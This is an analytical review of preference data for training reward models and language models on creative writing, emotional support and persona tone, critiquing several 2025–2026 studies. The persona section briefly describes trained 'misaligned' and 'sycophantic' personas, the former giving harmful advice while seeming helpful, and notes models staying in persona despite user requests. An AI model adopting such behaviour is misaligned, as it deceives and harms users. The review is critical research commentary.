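The 81.8% is one model's score in one language. Across both languages, the three reasoning reward models average about 64.5%, and the two weaker ones average 58%. In English, the scalar RM-Mistral-7B did as well as a reasoning model twice its size. Two of the untrained judges, Doubao-1.5-Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 66% and 64% across both languages, about the same as the reasoning reward models. Reasoning didn't reliably help the judges either. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English.

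A later test casts doubt on the 81.8%. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs. It reports 57.4% for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, very near the original 56.8%, so a general difference in method is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 points. The order of the answers might explain some of it. Xu and colleagues found that reversing the order changed RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 12 points on another benchmark, and *Beyond Correctness* doesn't mention randomising the order. Until someone explains the gap, the 81.8% is poor support for any conclusion. The highest score in the later test was 63.2%, for the researchers' own reward model, which writes a list of criteria for each prompt before it judges.

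The low average for scalar models is also hard to interpret. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have the same English scores in many genres, including 21.7% on scripts. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match so closely, so one set of results was probably copied by mistake. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, which makes it an odd choice for a test of taste. And although the average is near 50%, at least one model did better than guessing. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, far more than chance would plausibly produce.

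Ying and colleagues also describe "catastrophic" failures in particular genres. Their main example is AceMath-7B, which scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so there were evidently eleven pairs, of which AceMath-7B got two right. The 95% interval for its score runs from about 2% to 52%. They say that each category has at least 20 pairs in each language, but this can't be true of the Chinese part, which has 600 pairs when 51 categories would need at least 1,020.

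English poetry and scripts are also small genres, with about 25 and 23 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores between 58% and 70% in the five large English genres, and its highest and lowest scores are in these two small ones, with 80% on poetry and 35% on scripts. Scripts may be a real weakness, because 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on them, but the judges all saw much the same 23 pairs, so their scores are not independent evidence.

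### Readers' votes as labels

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where one user posts an idea, others reply with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and marked the one with more votes as chosen. This is cheap and draws on many readers, but a story may also gain votes because it was posted early. The researchers therefore used only pairs in which the later story had more votes. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with nearly equal votes. The chosen story was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until it was shorter as often as it was longer. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

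The filters mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy. With the timing rule but no length balancing, training on a million pairs gave 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story. The much smaller filtered set gave better results than either.

The best reward models trained on LitBench predicted the votes on 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Teaching a reward model to write out its reasoning before its verdict lowered accuracy to 72%, although WritingPreferenceBench suggests that this should help. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle varied preferences, also suggests that writing out the reasoning does not always help. Its best scalar model reached 67.7% on writing, compared with 62.4% for a model that generates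 its verdict as text.

LitBench consists of stories written by people, but developers want reward models to judge stories written by language models. To test this, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to select the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story selected as best 57% of the time and the one selected as worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these pairs. The reward model's preferences transferred to machine-written stories, but only weakly, given that the comparison was between the top and bottom of 64 stories.

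The votes come from Reddit. Fein and colleagues note that its users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also vote for social reasons. They read 50 pairs themselves and found that the winners often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay. A model trained on these votes may learn to write for Reddit's users.

The eleven annotators who labelled WritingPreferenceBench spent eight hours learning a rubric and practising on 50 examples with agreed scores. This training makes their labels more consistent, but partly by teaching them what to like. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) left more room for personal taste in one of its test sets, where three professional writers ranked short pieces by subjective preference and the majority decided.

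A reward model that has learned one standard can fail on another. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested several reward models, including WQRM from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, on picking the best of four stories. WQRM chose correctly 24% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. The correct answers came from people and from votes by four language models, which people then checked. WQRM may have done poorly partly because the stories were longer than the single paragraphs in its training prompts. The result shows that "good writing" can mean different things in different datasets, but not which standard is better.

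Xia and colleagues mixed several kinds of label in their training set of about 100,000 story pairs. In about 6,000 pairs, the chosen story is the one with more readers on Douban, a Chinese website. In another 30,000, the chosen story is by a person and the rejected one is a version that a language model deliberately made worse, for example by changing the ending. A language model labelled about half of the set. Early on, they tried pairing human stories directly with machine-written ones, but training converged quickly and the results were poor. They attribute this to the large gap in quality and the surface differences between the two kinds of text.

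They solved the problem by having language models write both stories. Only one model was given the human author's continuation, and its story was labeled as the chosen one. The final reward model picked the right story out of four 75% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. Part of that gain may be agreement with language models, which helped label both the training and the test data. But the reward model also did well when people alone ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, it picked the worse story less than 30% of the time.

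In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on LitBench together with code, mathematics and general assistance data. The model improved on both LitBench and a writing benchmark with expert labels, but because LitBench was mixed with other data, it is impossible to tell whether its Reddit votes helped the model predict the experts' choices.

### Training a model to be more creative

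Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, trained models to write creative text rather than only judge it, as a reward model does. They were responding to a common complaint that preference training makes a model's answers more alike. Nik Khah (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found a related effect in two open model families, whose short stories became more predictable after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO.

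Psychology researchers who study human creativity contributed people's answers to creativity tests, along with human raters' scores. The resulting collection, MuCE, has more than 200,000 answers, each scored by at least two raters. For training, Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only English answers on which all raters agreed, dropped the lowest-rated ones, and paired answers to the same prompt whose scores differed by at least 5 on a scale from 10 to 50. This gave 42,058 pairs from 142 prompts.

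Very few of the pairs involve creative writing in the usual sense. The largest group, with 10,865 pairs, comes from a test about consequences. Other prompts ask for research questions, experiments, hypotheses or unusual uses for an object, and the answers are often a sentence or two. Stories account for 1,498 pairs and essays for 174, together 4% of the total.

The training method changes how much each pair counts in DPO:

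loss = (λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality) × DPO loss

The four scores describe the chosen answer, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the λs set their importance:

- Diversity is the average distance in meaning between the answer and the other chosen answers to the same prompt.
- Novelty starts from the average distance in meaning between the words within an answer, and measures how far this differs from the same figure for the other chosen answers.
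- Surprise is how improbable the answer is according to another language model, Gemma-2-27B.
- Quality is the score from an existing reward model.

Suppose every λ except the one for quality is 1. A chosen answer with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 gives its pair a weight of 2.1, while one with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a weight of 0.6, so the first pair counts 3.5 times as much. The loss makes the model learn more from pairs in which people liked something unusual, but it doesn't directly reward the model for writing something novel.

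The measures are crude. Novelty is an absolute difference, so a text counts as novel whether its words are unusually close in meaning or unusually far apart. The quality score comes from a Skywork reward model that picked the best of four stories only 33% of the time in Xia and colleagues' tests.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, first with SFT on highly rated answers and then with the new loss. They tested the models on new prompts from five of the training tasks and on two held-out tasks, writing poems and finishing a sentence. The trained models scored higher on novelty, diversity and surprise than the original models and GPT-4o, with little loss of quality. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs also beat the existing models, so much of the benefit came from the data. Adding the quality term raised quality but reduced the other gains.

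This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The test used the same formulas for novelty, diversity and surprise as the training, and the quality score came from a reward model trained on the same preference pairs. The main results are also averages over all tasks, so they don't show how well the models did on poems.

The human test is more convincing but small. Fifteen people made 320 comparisons of endings for four unfinished sentences, such as one that begins "When I got on the school bus". They judged the model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than every baseline, including GPT-4o and ordinary DPO. The researchers showed only the outputs from each model that scored best on the automatic measures, so the result is weak evidence about a typical answer. Still, the training data had no sentence-completion task, so some of the gain transferred to a new kind of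 writing.

On NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark of 100 prompts that each have many acceptable answers, the models set a record for novelty. However, the model trained only with SFT scored higher on quality than any model trained with the new loss.

The researchers also noticed more unsafe or toxic answers, even to harmless prompts, but they give no figures. The cause is uncertain. Rewarding unexpected answers might itself make unsafe ones more likely, or the cause could be the 424 training pairs taken from tests of "malevolent creativity", in which people think up harmful ideas. Training without those pairs would help separate the two explanations. The paper also reports no results on ground-truth benchmarks such as MMLU, so the effect on knowledge and reasoning is unknown.

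### From one kind of writing to another

Work from 2026 only partly answers whether gains transfer between genres. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a reward model that agreed with human judgements of creativity 68% of the time, then used it to train a story-writing model. That model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall story quality, but it was trained for that task, so the result doesn't show whether the gain transfers to other genres.

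Xu and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on general preference data, with no specialised writing set, could improve creative writing. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer prompts twice, used the reward model to label the better answer, and trained Qwen on the resulting pairs with DPO. On WildBench, a chat benchmark with an LLM judge, the score for creative tasks rose from 50.1 to 55.2, coding from 45.0 to 53.1, and mathematics from 47.1 to 49.5. On IFEval, where a program checks the answers, the average rose from 77.3 to 80.4. Creative writing can therefore improve without making a model worse at following instructions, at least when the preference data covers both.

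The most direct study of genre uses SFT instead of preference pairs. In *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that most writing data is stories, so a model may learn to tell a story without learning how a rap verse or a film script works. They made 50,000 examples in 13 genres. GPT-5-mini wrote the prompts, using Reddit story prompts for themes and a list of conventions for each genre, such as rhyme scheme for rap. A large Qwen model wrote the answers. The novelty score of the trained model's outputs rose from 3.87 with story data alone to 4.81 with all 13 genres.

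More novel writing isn't necessarily better, and the comparison with other writing datasets is less clear. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets, and their own gave the best score on WritingBench, a test of varied writing tasks. The scores were 59.1 with their dataset, 56.4 and 55.5 with the other two, and 56.1 for the original model. On the creative part of Arena-Hard, their dataset again gave the best score of the three, but at 7.5 it was slightly below the original model's 8.0. Training on all 50,000 of their examples raised the score to 34.2. The amount of data, or imitation of the much larger model that wrote the answers, may therefore matter as much as the range of genres.

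## Emotional support: pairs labelled by experts, volunteers and online communities

A comforting reply is meant for one person, who almost never labels the training data. Forum members, paid strangers, psychologists and language models label it instead, and they may not share that person's view of what helps. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) cites studies in which patients' ratings of their clinicians' empathy often differed from the clinicians' own ratings. The paper used lay annotators partly for this reason.

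### Votes first, then ratings

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a model to help volunteers on mental health forums write better replies, and kept it small enough for a forum to run itself. They started from Mistral-7B and more than 310,000 post-and-comment pairs from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum where people in crisis seek support. After SFT on 42,503 well-rated comments, they built preference pairs from votes. The chosen comment came from the top 2% by score and the rejected one from the bottom 15%, with both from the same thread and at least 15 points apart. In other pairs, the chosen answer was a popular human comment and the rejected one was a reply by the SFT model. The total was 4,390 pairs.

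As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, upvotes may reflect visibility, popularity or what feels good to bystanders. Unlike LitBench, their selection also has no rule about when a text was posted. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), which also drew on Reddit support threads, found downvoted comments too unreliable to use as rejected answers, so GPT-4.1 wrote those instead, following a list of 11 kinds of bad support, such as emotional invalidation and misguided positivity.

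Kim and colleagues used ratings from crowd workers for a second round of training. Each worker saw posts with a reply from Reddit, from GPT-5-nano (a small OpenAI model) or from the newly trained model. The workers rated each reply from 1 to 5 for readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. When two replies to the same post were paired, the one with the higher average rating became the chosen answer. After dropping ties and conflicting cases, the researchers had 675 pairs from 840 rated replies.

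Averaging gives the five qualities equal weight. A reply that scores 3 for empathy and 5 for everything else averages 4.6, so it ranks above a reply that scores 5 for empathy and 4 for everything else, which averages 4.2. A model trained on these pairs therefore learns a mixture of qualities and can prefer a reply with better practical advice to a warmer one.

Crowd workers evaluated the model after each round, on different posts.

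| Quality | After votes: model / GPT-5-nano | After ratings too: model / GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.36 / 4.27 | 4.41 / 4.34 |
| Connection | 3.98 / 3.87 | 4.06 / 3.97 |
| Actionability | 4.04 / 4.39 | 4.24 / 4.32 |
| Safety | 4.47 / 4.52 | 4.49 / 4.59 |

The paper also compares the model with the Reddit comments. The model's lead on empathy grew from 49% to 106% in the second round, but much of this happened because the second batch of comments got lower ratings. Their connection rating, for example, fell from 2.69 to 1.94. GPT-5-nano is a steadier baseline. Against it, the model clearly improved only on actionability, from 0.35 points behind to 0.08 behind. Its small leads on empathy and connection hardly changed.

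The model's replies also grew from 239 words to 331, more than twice the length of GPT-5-nano's, although its prompt asked for concise support. Longer replies have room for more advice, so length may explain part of the gain. Some pairs in the first round taught the model to prefer human comments to machine-written replies, but in the second round the human comment must usually have been the rejected one, because the crowd workers rated Reddit comments far below both models' replies.

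Kim and colleagues tested the model outside Reddit on 100 cases from CounselBench, a counselling benchmark. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, gave it 4.83 for empathy and 4.74 overall, close to the scores of much larger models. The model offered unsolicited medical advice in about 10% of its answers, compared with 1% to 5% for the other models. The paper doesn't report a CounselBench score for Mistral-7B before training, so it is unclear how much of this result came from the preference data. It also reports no tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

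### The wording of the question

*Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that plays a client with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise. General-purpose models are poor at this because their developers train them to be positive and supportive.

The researchers first used SFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B to play clients from 3,042 real conversations, each with a profile of the client's symptoms and circumstances. Ten mental health professionals then each chatted with the model in at least three sessions. At every turn they saw two replies and chose the one "more aligned with a real depressed person" with the given profile. They preferred one reply in 82.0% of 317 judgements, rated the two equally good in 16.1% and equally bad in 1.9%. Of the about 260 clear choices, the researchers kept 250 after removing those with low confidence.

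Suppose the profile describes severe hopelessness. One reply insists that nothing will ever help, and the other thanks the counsellor and promises to go for a walk. A professional asked which reply better fits the profile would probably choose the first. If the question were which reply is more hopeful, the same professional would choose the second, and DPO would train the model in the opposite direction on the same two replies.

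The wording of rating questions matters for safety too. The crowd workers in Kim and colleagues' study rated whether a reply "avoids harmful, judgmental, or risky suggestions". A reply to a suicidal person could get full marks on that question without mentioning emergency help.

Fifteen other counsellors and senior psychology students rated Eeyore above two patient simulators based on GPT-4o on all five measures of realism and fit to the profile, although some differences were not statistically significant. An automated interviewer gave the three nearly equal scores for how well they portrayed the severity of symptoms (4.29, 4.22 and 4.28). Liu and colleagues did not test the training stages separately, so it is unclear what the 250 expert choices added. They also tested only realism and fit to the profile. It would be useful to know whether a model trained to sound hopeless still does so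 when a real user asks it for help.

### Where the rejected answers come from

Before the professionals got involved, Liu and colleagues trained Eeyore on 1,933 pairs without human labels. Sampling two replies from the same profile didn't work, because the model already matched 96% of a profile's attributes on average and the replies were too alike. So they changed 30% of the attributes, for example from severe to mild symptoms, and used the reply to the altered profile as the rejected reply. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o scored the original reply higher for fit to its profile and the rejected reply was still fairly probable under the original profile. Without the second condition, the model might have learned only to avoid text it would never have written anyway.

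In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used their models' own mistakes as rejected answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on ESConv, a public collection of conversations in which crowd workers offer emotional support, and then had the models answer the same conversations. The human supporter's reply became the chosen answer, and the model's reply became the rejected one if it lacked empathy, relied on a template or moved on from the person's feelings too early. Three psychologists labelled examples of these errors, and a language model used the examples to label the rest. This produced 11,887 pairs.

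In one conversation, a person whose girlfriend left because of the time they spent on small online jobs explains that the jobs were meant to pay for a gift for her. The rejected reply expresses sympathy and says she should be more understanding. The chosen reply expresses regret that she didn't appreciate the effort, and is the only one of the two that refers to what the person did.

Other labels are less convincing. In one pair, a person who has lost a job asks how the supporter got through the same thing and whether savings helped. The rejected reply says to make a plan and is labelled as moving on too early. But the chosen reply also goes straight to advice, about putting money aside and researching businesses, even though the instructions for filtering the pairs forbid this. It is better mainly because it answers the question. Chosen replies are also about 50% longer on average (125 characters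 against 84), so a model trained with DPO could lower its loss by learning to write longer replies.

A further 21,370 pairs cover the choice of strategy, such as asking a question or sharing a similar experience. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to pick the strategy and another to write the reply, so that poor wording would not count against a good strategy. With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, DPO raised the Llama version's empathy score from 2.39 to 2.64 out of 5 and its helpfulness score from 1.95 to 2.17. Its professionalism score stayed at about 2.7. That score had been 3.24 before fine-tuning, so the drop came from SFT on the crowd workers' conversations. Zhang and colleagues ran all their tests on ESConv and did not test unrelated tasks.

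Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support*, build preference pairs without a separate judge. Their model drafts a reply, infers the user's personality and feelings, criticises the draft and rewrites it. The rewrite becomes the chosen answer and the draft the rejected one. After DPO, the improved model produces new pairs for another round. If a rewrite is more than twice as long as the draft, the researchers replace it with a reference answer from an existing dataset, which limits the bias towards length. The method assumes that the rewrite is better than the draft, without requiring anyone to confirm it.

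Ratings from people who chatted with the models mostly supported that assumption. Fifty undergraduates rated the models trained with one and two rounds of DPO above the SFT version, and four graduate students preferred them in direct comparisons. Ye and colleagues did not calculate how well the raters agreed because they considered it impractical with so many participants. Some of the published replies are still questionable. When a struggling researcher says they want to drop out, the final model answers that "quitting isn't an option yet".

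Ye and colleagues also ran ground-truth benchmarks, which the other groups did not. The scores are for Llama-3-8B.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After two rounds of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.1 | 73.9 | 73.5 |
| IFEval | 60.9 | 58.0 | 55.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 52.7 | 49.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 43.2 | 45.4 | 44.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 39.6 | 37.2 | 37.6 |
| Average | 54.9 | 53.5 | 52.1 |

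They conclude that the model keeps strong reasoning and instruction-following skills. That is broadly fair, but the average score fell by 2.8 points, about half of it during DPO. Nearly all the loss in mathematics came from SFT, while the TruthfulQA score fell only during DPO. The results cover one model and have no margins of error, so the smaller changes may be noise. The SFT data included 500 general instruction examples. SFT on emotional support data alone gave an average of 50.9, so mixing in other data seems to have limited the loss, as it did for InstructGPT.

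In all these datasets, the two replies in a pair can differ in several ways at once. *StageWell* (2026), a Chinese dataset of support conversations, tries to prevent this by correcting one localised fault in each rejected reply to produce the chosen one. The two should then differ mainly in that fault.

### Sorting old votes by reason

Another approach is to look for pairs about tone in a large set of general preferences. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, did this with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, keeping 18,319 after removing ties, long conversations and languages other than English. Given both answers and the winner, GPT-4o listed likely reasons for each vote. The researchers merged the resulting 4,469 distinct reasons into broader categories. The 21 categories that each appeared in at least 1% of the data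 covered more than 89% of the original reasons.

Clarity appeared in 48% of the pairs, thoroughness in 39%, conciseness in 15%, engagement in 11% and humour in 1.4%. Tone and reassurance fell under the category "Environment", which appeared in 1.3%, or about 240 pairs.

The original voters never gave their reasons. To check GPT-4o's guesses at them, Vodrahalli and colleagues told 50 people which answer had won and asked why most people would prefer it. The 50 people picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. This shows that the reasons are plausible, but the original voters may have had different ones.

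The researchers then trained Qwen2-7B and Ministral-8B with DPO on each category separately, holding out half of its pairs for testing. Training on the "concise" pairs cut the length of answers by about 60%. Length can be measured directly, but for the other qualities an LLM judge checked three desirable and three undesirable features, giving a score from −3 to 3. The engagement score rose by 0.53 for Qwen and 0.58 for Ministral, and the humour score by 0.44 and 0.33. The tone score rose by only 0.16 for Ministral and did not change significantly for Qwen, perhaps because each model was trained on only about 120 pairs.

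Vodrahalli and colleagues report significant gains in roughly 40% of cases, but their results list 14 gains and three losses among 42 combinations of model and category. The gains alone are 33%, so the 40% seems to include the losses. Even when we know why people preferred an answer, DPO may not teach that quality. In one of the losses, training on pairs about clarity made Ministral less clear according to the judge, although this was the largest category, with over 4,000 training pairs.

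They also tested each model only on the quality it was trained for. In their example of a concise answer, a list of six techniques for making models interpretable becomes one paragraph about two of them. That may suit the user, who had asked for a single constraint, but it is unclear how much accuracy or useful detail the shorter answers generally lose.

### When judges disagree

Zhang and colleagues asked three licensed psychology experts to rate single replies and to compare replies from two versions of their system. They measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Comparing replies instead of rating them singly raised agreement on fluency from 0.41 to 0.62, but agreement on empathy only from 0.42 to 0.45.

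Most datasets leave such disagreement out of the training labels. For *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three annotators judged each of about 2,800 pairs, and the majority vote set the label. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reports that judgements of empathy vary greatly between people, and orders replies by their median rating. Each of Eeyore's pairs came from a live conversation with one professional, so the professionals could not disagree about a pair.

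With majority labels, DPO treats a vote of two to one exactly like a unanimous one. Its loss keeps falling as the modelled probability that the chosen answer wins approaches 1, even if a third of the annotators preferred the other answer. A developer could use the vote shares instead. If m is the margin inside the DPO loss, the loss for a vote of two to one becomes

loss = −⅔ log σ(m) − ⅓ log σ(−m)

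This is lowest when σ(m) = ⅔, or m ≈ 0.69, so training would stop pushing the two answers apart at that point.

Vote shares still don't show why people disagreed. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) examined three datasets of emotion labels and found that some categories overlap and some annotators apply labels more broadly than others. An even split could therefore come from vague categories or from real differences in how people react.

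At least some of the differences in how people judge empathy are real. In a pilot study for *EMPA* (2026), annotators had to judge replies on behalf of people unlike themselves, such as elite climbers or people with rare diseases, and often fell back on stereotypes. The same reply could comfort one person and patronise another. The best remedy would be to collect ratings from people who match each description, but *EMPA* describes this as rarely realistic at scale.

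## Personas: tone taught from pairs written by models

A developer who can't find suitable people to judge tone can instead write a description of the tone and have a language model produce the preferred answers. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the first open recipe for doing this and releases the data and trained models. Character training shapes a model's personality, values or manner rather than the content of its answers. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do it without disclosing the details, and Lambert, a co-author of the paper, describes it as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

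Maiya and colleagues trained each of three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on 11 personas. Eight are mostly about manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three are more about values. The "loving" persona is gentle and validates feelings, the "flourishing" persona is candid and puts human welfare first, and the "misaligned" persona gives harmful advice while seeming helpful.

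### From a description to a preference pair

Each persona begins with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. One line for the sarcastic persona begins "I frequently use dry humor and deadpan delivery". Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) later found support for this phrasing in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, where statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than conditional procedures on all four models they trained.

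For each statement, the researchers wrote five prompts and had Llama 3.3 70B write 45 more, which gives about 500 prompts per persona. Many, such as "Explain entropy simply" in the remorseful set, have no obvious link to the trait. The researchers also added general prompts from the LIMA dataset.

Two models then answer every prompt. The teacher is GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It receives the constitution in its system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) and is told not to mention its traits. Its answer is labeled as chosen. The student, the model in training, sees only the user's prompt, and its ordinary answer is labeled as rejected. The labels depend only on which model wrote each answer, so nobody compares the two. The training data leave out the constitution, so the student has to learn the tone without instructions.

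For a poetic persona and the prompt "What's the population of the US?", the rejected answer would be Llama's ordinary reply, a single sentence giving a figure of about 332 million. The chosen answer would be the teacher's, with poetic imagery around its own figure. After DPO, Llama compared the population to "rivers flowing through time" and put it at "approximately 336,698,000". After the second stage of training, its figure was about 334 million. The tone changed as intended, but the number changed too. DPO raises the probability of the teacher's whole answer, including any mistakes in it.

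The researchers set β to 0.1 and added two terms to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − 0.1 × log p(chosen) + penalty for departing from the reference model

The middle term discourages the model from making the chosen answer less probable, which can happen with DPO alone. The penalty compares the two models' predictions for each token (a word or part of a word) and keeps training stable.

The teacher's answers differ from the student's in more than tone. When a user asked about a neighbour's barking dog, the original Llama gave a numbered list of six points, while the nonchalant version wrote one casual paragraph. When a user said that their grandfather was dying, the original gave seven pieces of advice, including one about palliative care. The loving version expressed sympathy and asked about the user's memories of him, but gave no advice. Many people would prefer that reply, but the change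 in content doesn't fit the paper's claim that character training changes "manner over content".

Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Persona Cartography* by having the teacher also write the rejected answers. They used a modified version of the recipe to raise or lower five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, and found that the change made the traits less entangled. Using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher instead of GLM made almost no difference.

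### Twelve thousand transcripts with no rejected answers

After DPO, each model writes its own data for a round of SFT. It answers ten prompts about itself 1,000 times each, writing, for example, a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. In one biography, the Llama model trained to be nonchalant expanded its name to "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". Each model also generates 2,000 transcripts of ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The constitution is in the prompt when the model writes this data, but not when it trains on it.

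The second stage can change habits that DPO doesn't. When asked for a haiku, the original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after DPO, and compared its thoughts to popcorn only after the second stage. The preference pairs therefore don't explain all of the finished models' results, so comparisons with the DPO-only versions are useful.

### Which traits the answers show

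Maiya and colleagues measure a chatbot's personality through what they call revealed preferences rather than by asking it, because earlier studies found that such self-reports correlate only weakly with people's impressions. They give the model a system prompt that names two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and instructs it to pick one and answer in that manner without revealing its choice. The model then answers a prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and GLM 4.5 Air labels which of the two traits the answer shows. With 144 traits and 25,000 answers, each trait appears in about 350 comparisons.

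The results become Elo scores, a rating system from chess:

P(answer shows A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means a 64% probability of winning a comparison, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

Training strengthened the intended traits and weakened opposing ones, even though the constitutions mostly describe desired behaviour. For example, arrogance became less common with both the loving and the flourishing persona, but the flourishing one was more focused on ethics and less sycophantic. The three models also became more alike. Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. Training on the loving constitution raised the average rank correlation between their trait scores from 0.44 to 0.87.

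The tone clearly carried over to new prompts, but this is a fairly mild form of transfer because the training data already included general questions. The convergence is also unsurprising, since all three models learned from the same teacher. Part of the convergence may be statistical, because training spread the trait scores further apart, which makes their rankings less sensitive to noise.

A more serious problem is that the same model, GLM, was both teacher and judge. The chosen answers reflect how GLM writes a loving reply, and GLM then judged which answers looked loving. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that this may be circular and recommend using human raters and other judges.

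*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) tested the loving Llama without GLM. A group of models judged one another's answers against a constitution, and the models that scored best got the most weight as judges. The original Llama scored 1426, the lowest of six models, and the trained version scored 1573. However, the group also included a Llama with the loving constitution in its prompt. By the paper's formula, the two loving versions together held about half of the judging weight, so this check is not fully independent either.

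*Persona Cartography* has better evidence. It calibrated its LLM judge against a panel validated by people, and it trained six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its abstract reports that strengthening the training's effect moved each trait largely as intended. The method therefore doesn't seem to depend on GLM's judgement or to work only on very small models.

### Trying to break the persona

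The Llama given the loving constitution only in its prompt scored 1579 on *EigenBench*, slightly above the trained version. If prompting works as well as training, the case for training depends on whether the persona lasts.

Maiya and colleagues added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to 500 prompts and trained a classifier to identify the persona from the answer. Personas created by a system prompt often reverted to the usual assistant style. Activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations during text generation, worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. The trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average, and the second stage of training made them easier to recognise.

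In another test, the original model answered first in its ordinary style, and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly. It also shows how often GLM judged the fully trained model's answers more coherent than the alternative.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
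| F1 after DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1 after both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence win rate against prompting | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Coherence win rate against steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| Coherence win rate against DPO only | 77% | 75% | 88% |

Gemma's 57% against prompting has a standard error of six points, so the two methods may be tied. Without a comparison with the original models, it is also unclear whether character training made the answers less coherent.

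Robustness can also be a fault. One of the instructions meant to break the persona is "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style", which is a reasonable request from a user. A model that stays sarcastic after this request does well on the test but fails to follow the instruction. Maiya and colleagues did not run IFEval, which would have helped show whether their models had become worse at following instructions in general.

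The personas are much weaker outside chat. *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of ten of the released personas on each of the three models. On ordinary chat prompts, the same type of classifier reached F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94. When the models worked through tasks with simulated software tools and had to finish by sending an email, the scores on the email text fell to between 0.29 and 0.55. With DPO alone, the email scores were 0.18 to 0.26, while guessing would give about 0.09.

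Some of this drop may be appropriate, since a sarcastic assistant perhaps shouldn't write sarcastic emails on a user's behalf. A commenter on the post suggested that the models might also tone down their personas in emails written during a chat. The classifier was trained on chat answers, so it may also be worse at recognising a persona in an email. Still, a developer who tested the tone only in chat would overestimate how widely it applies.

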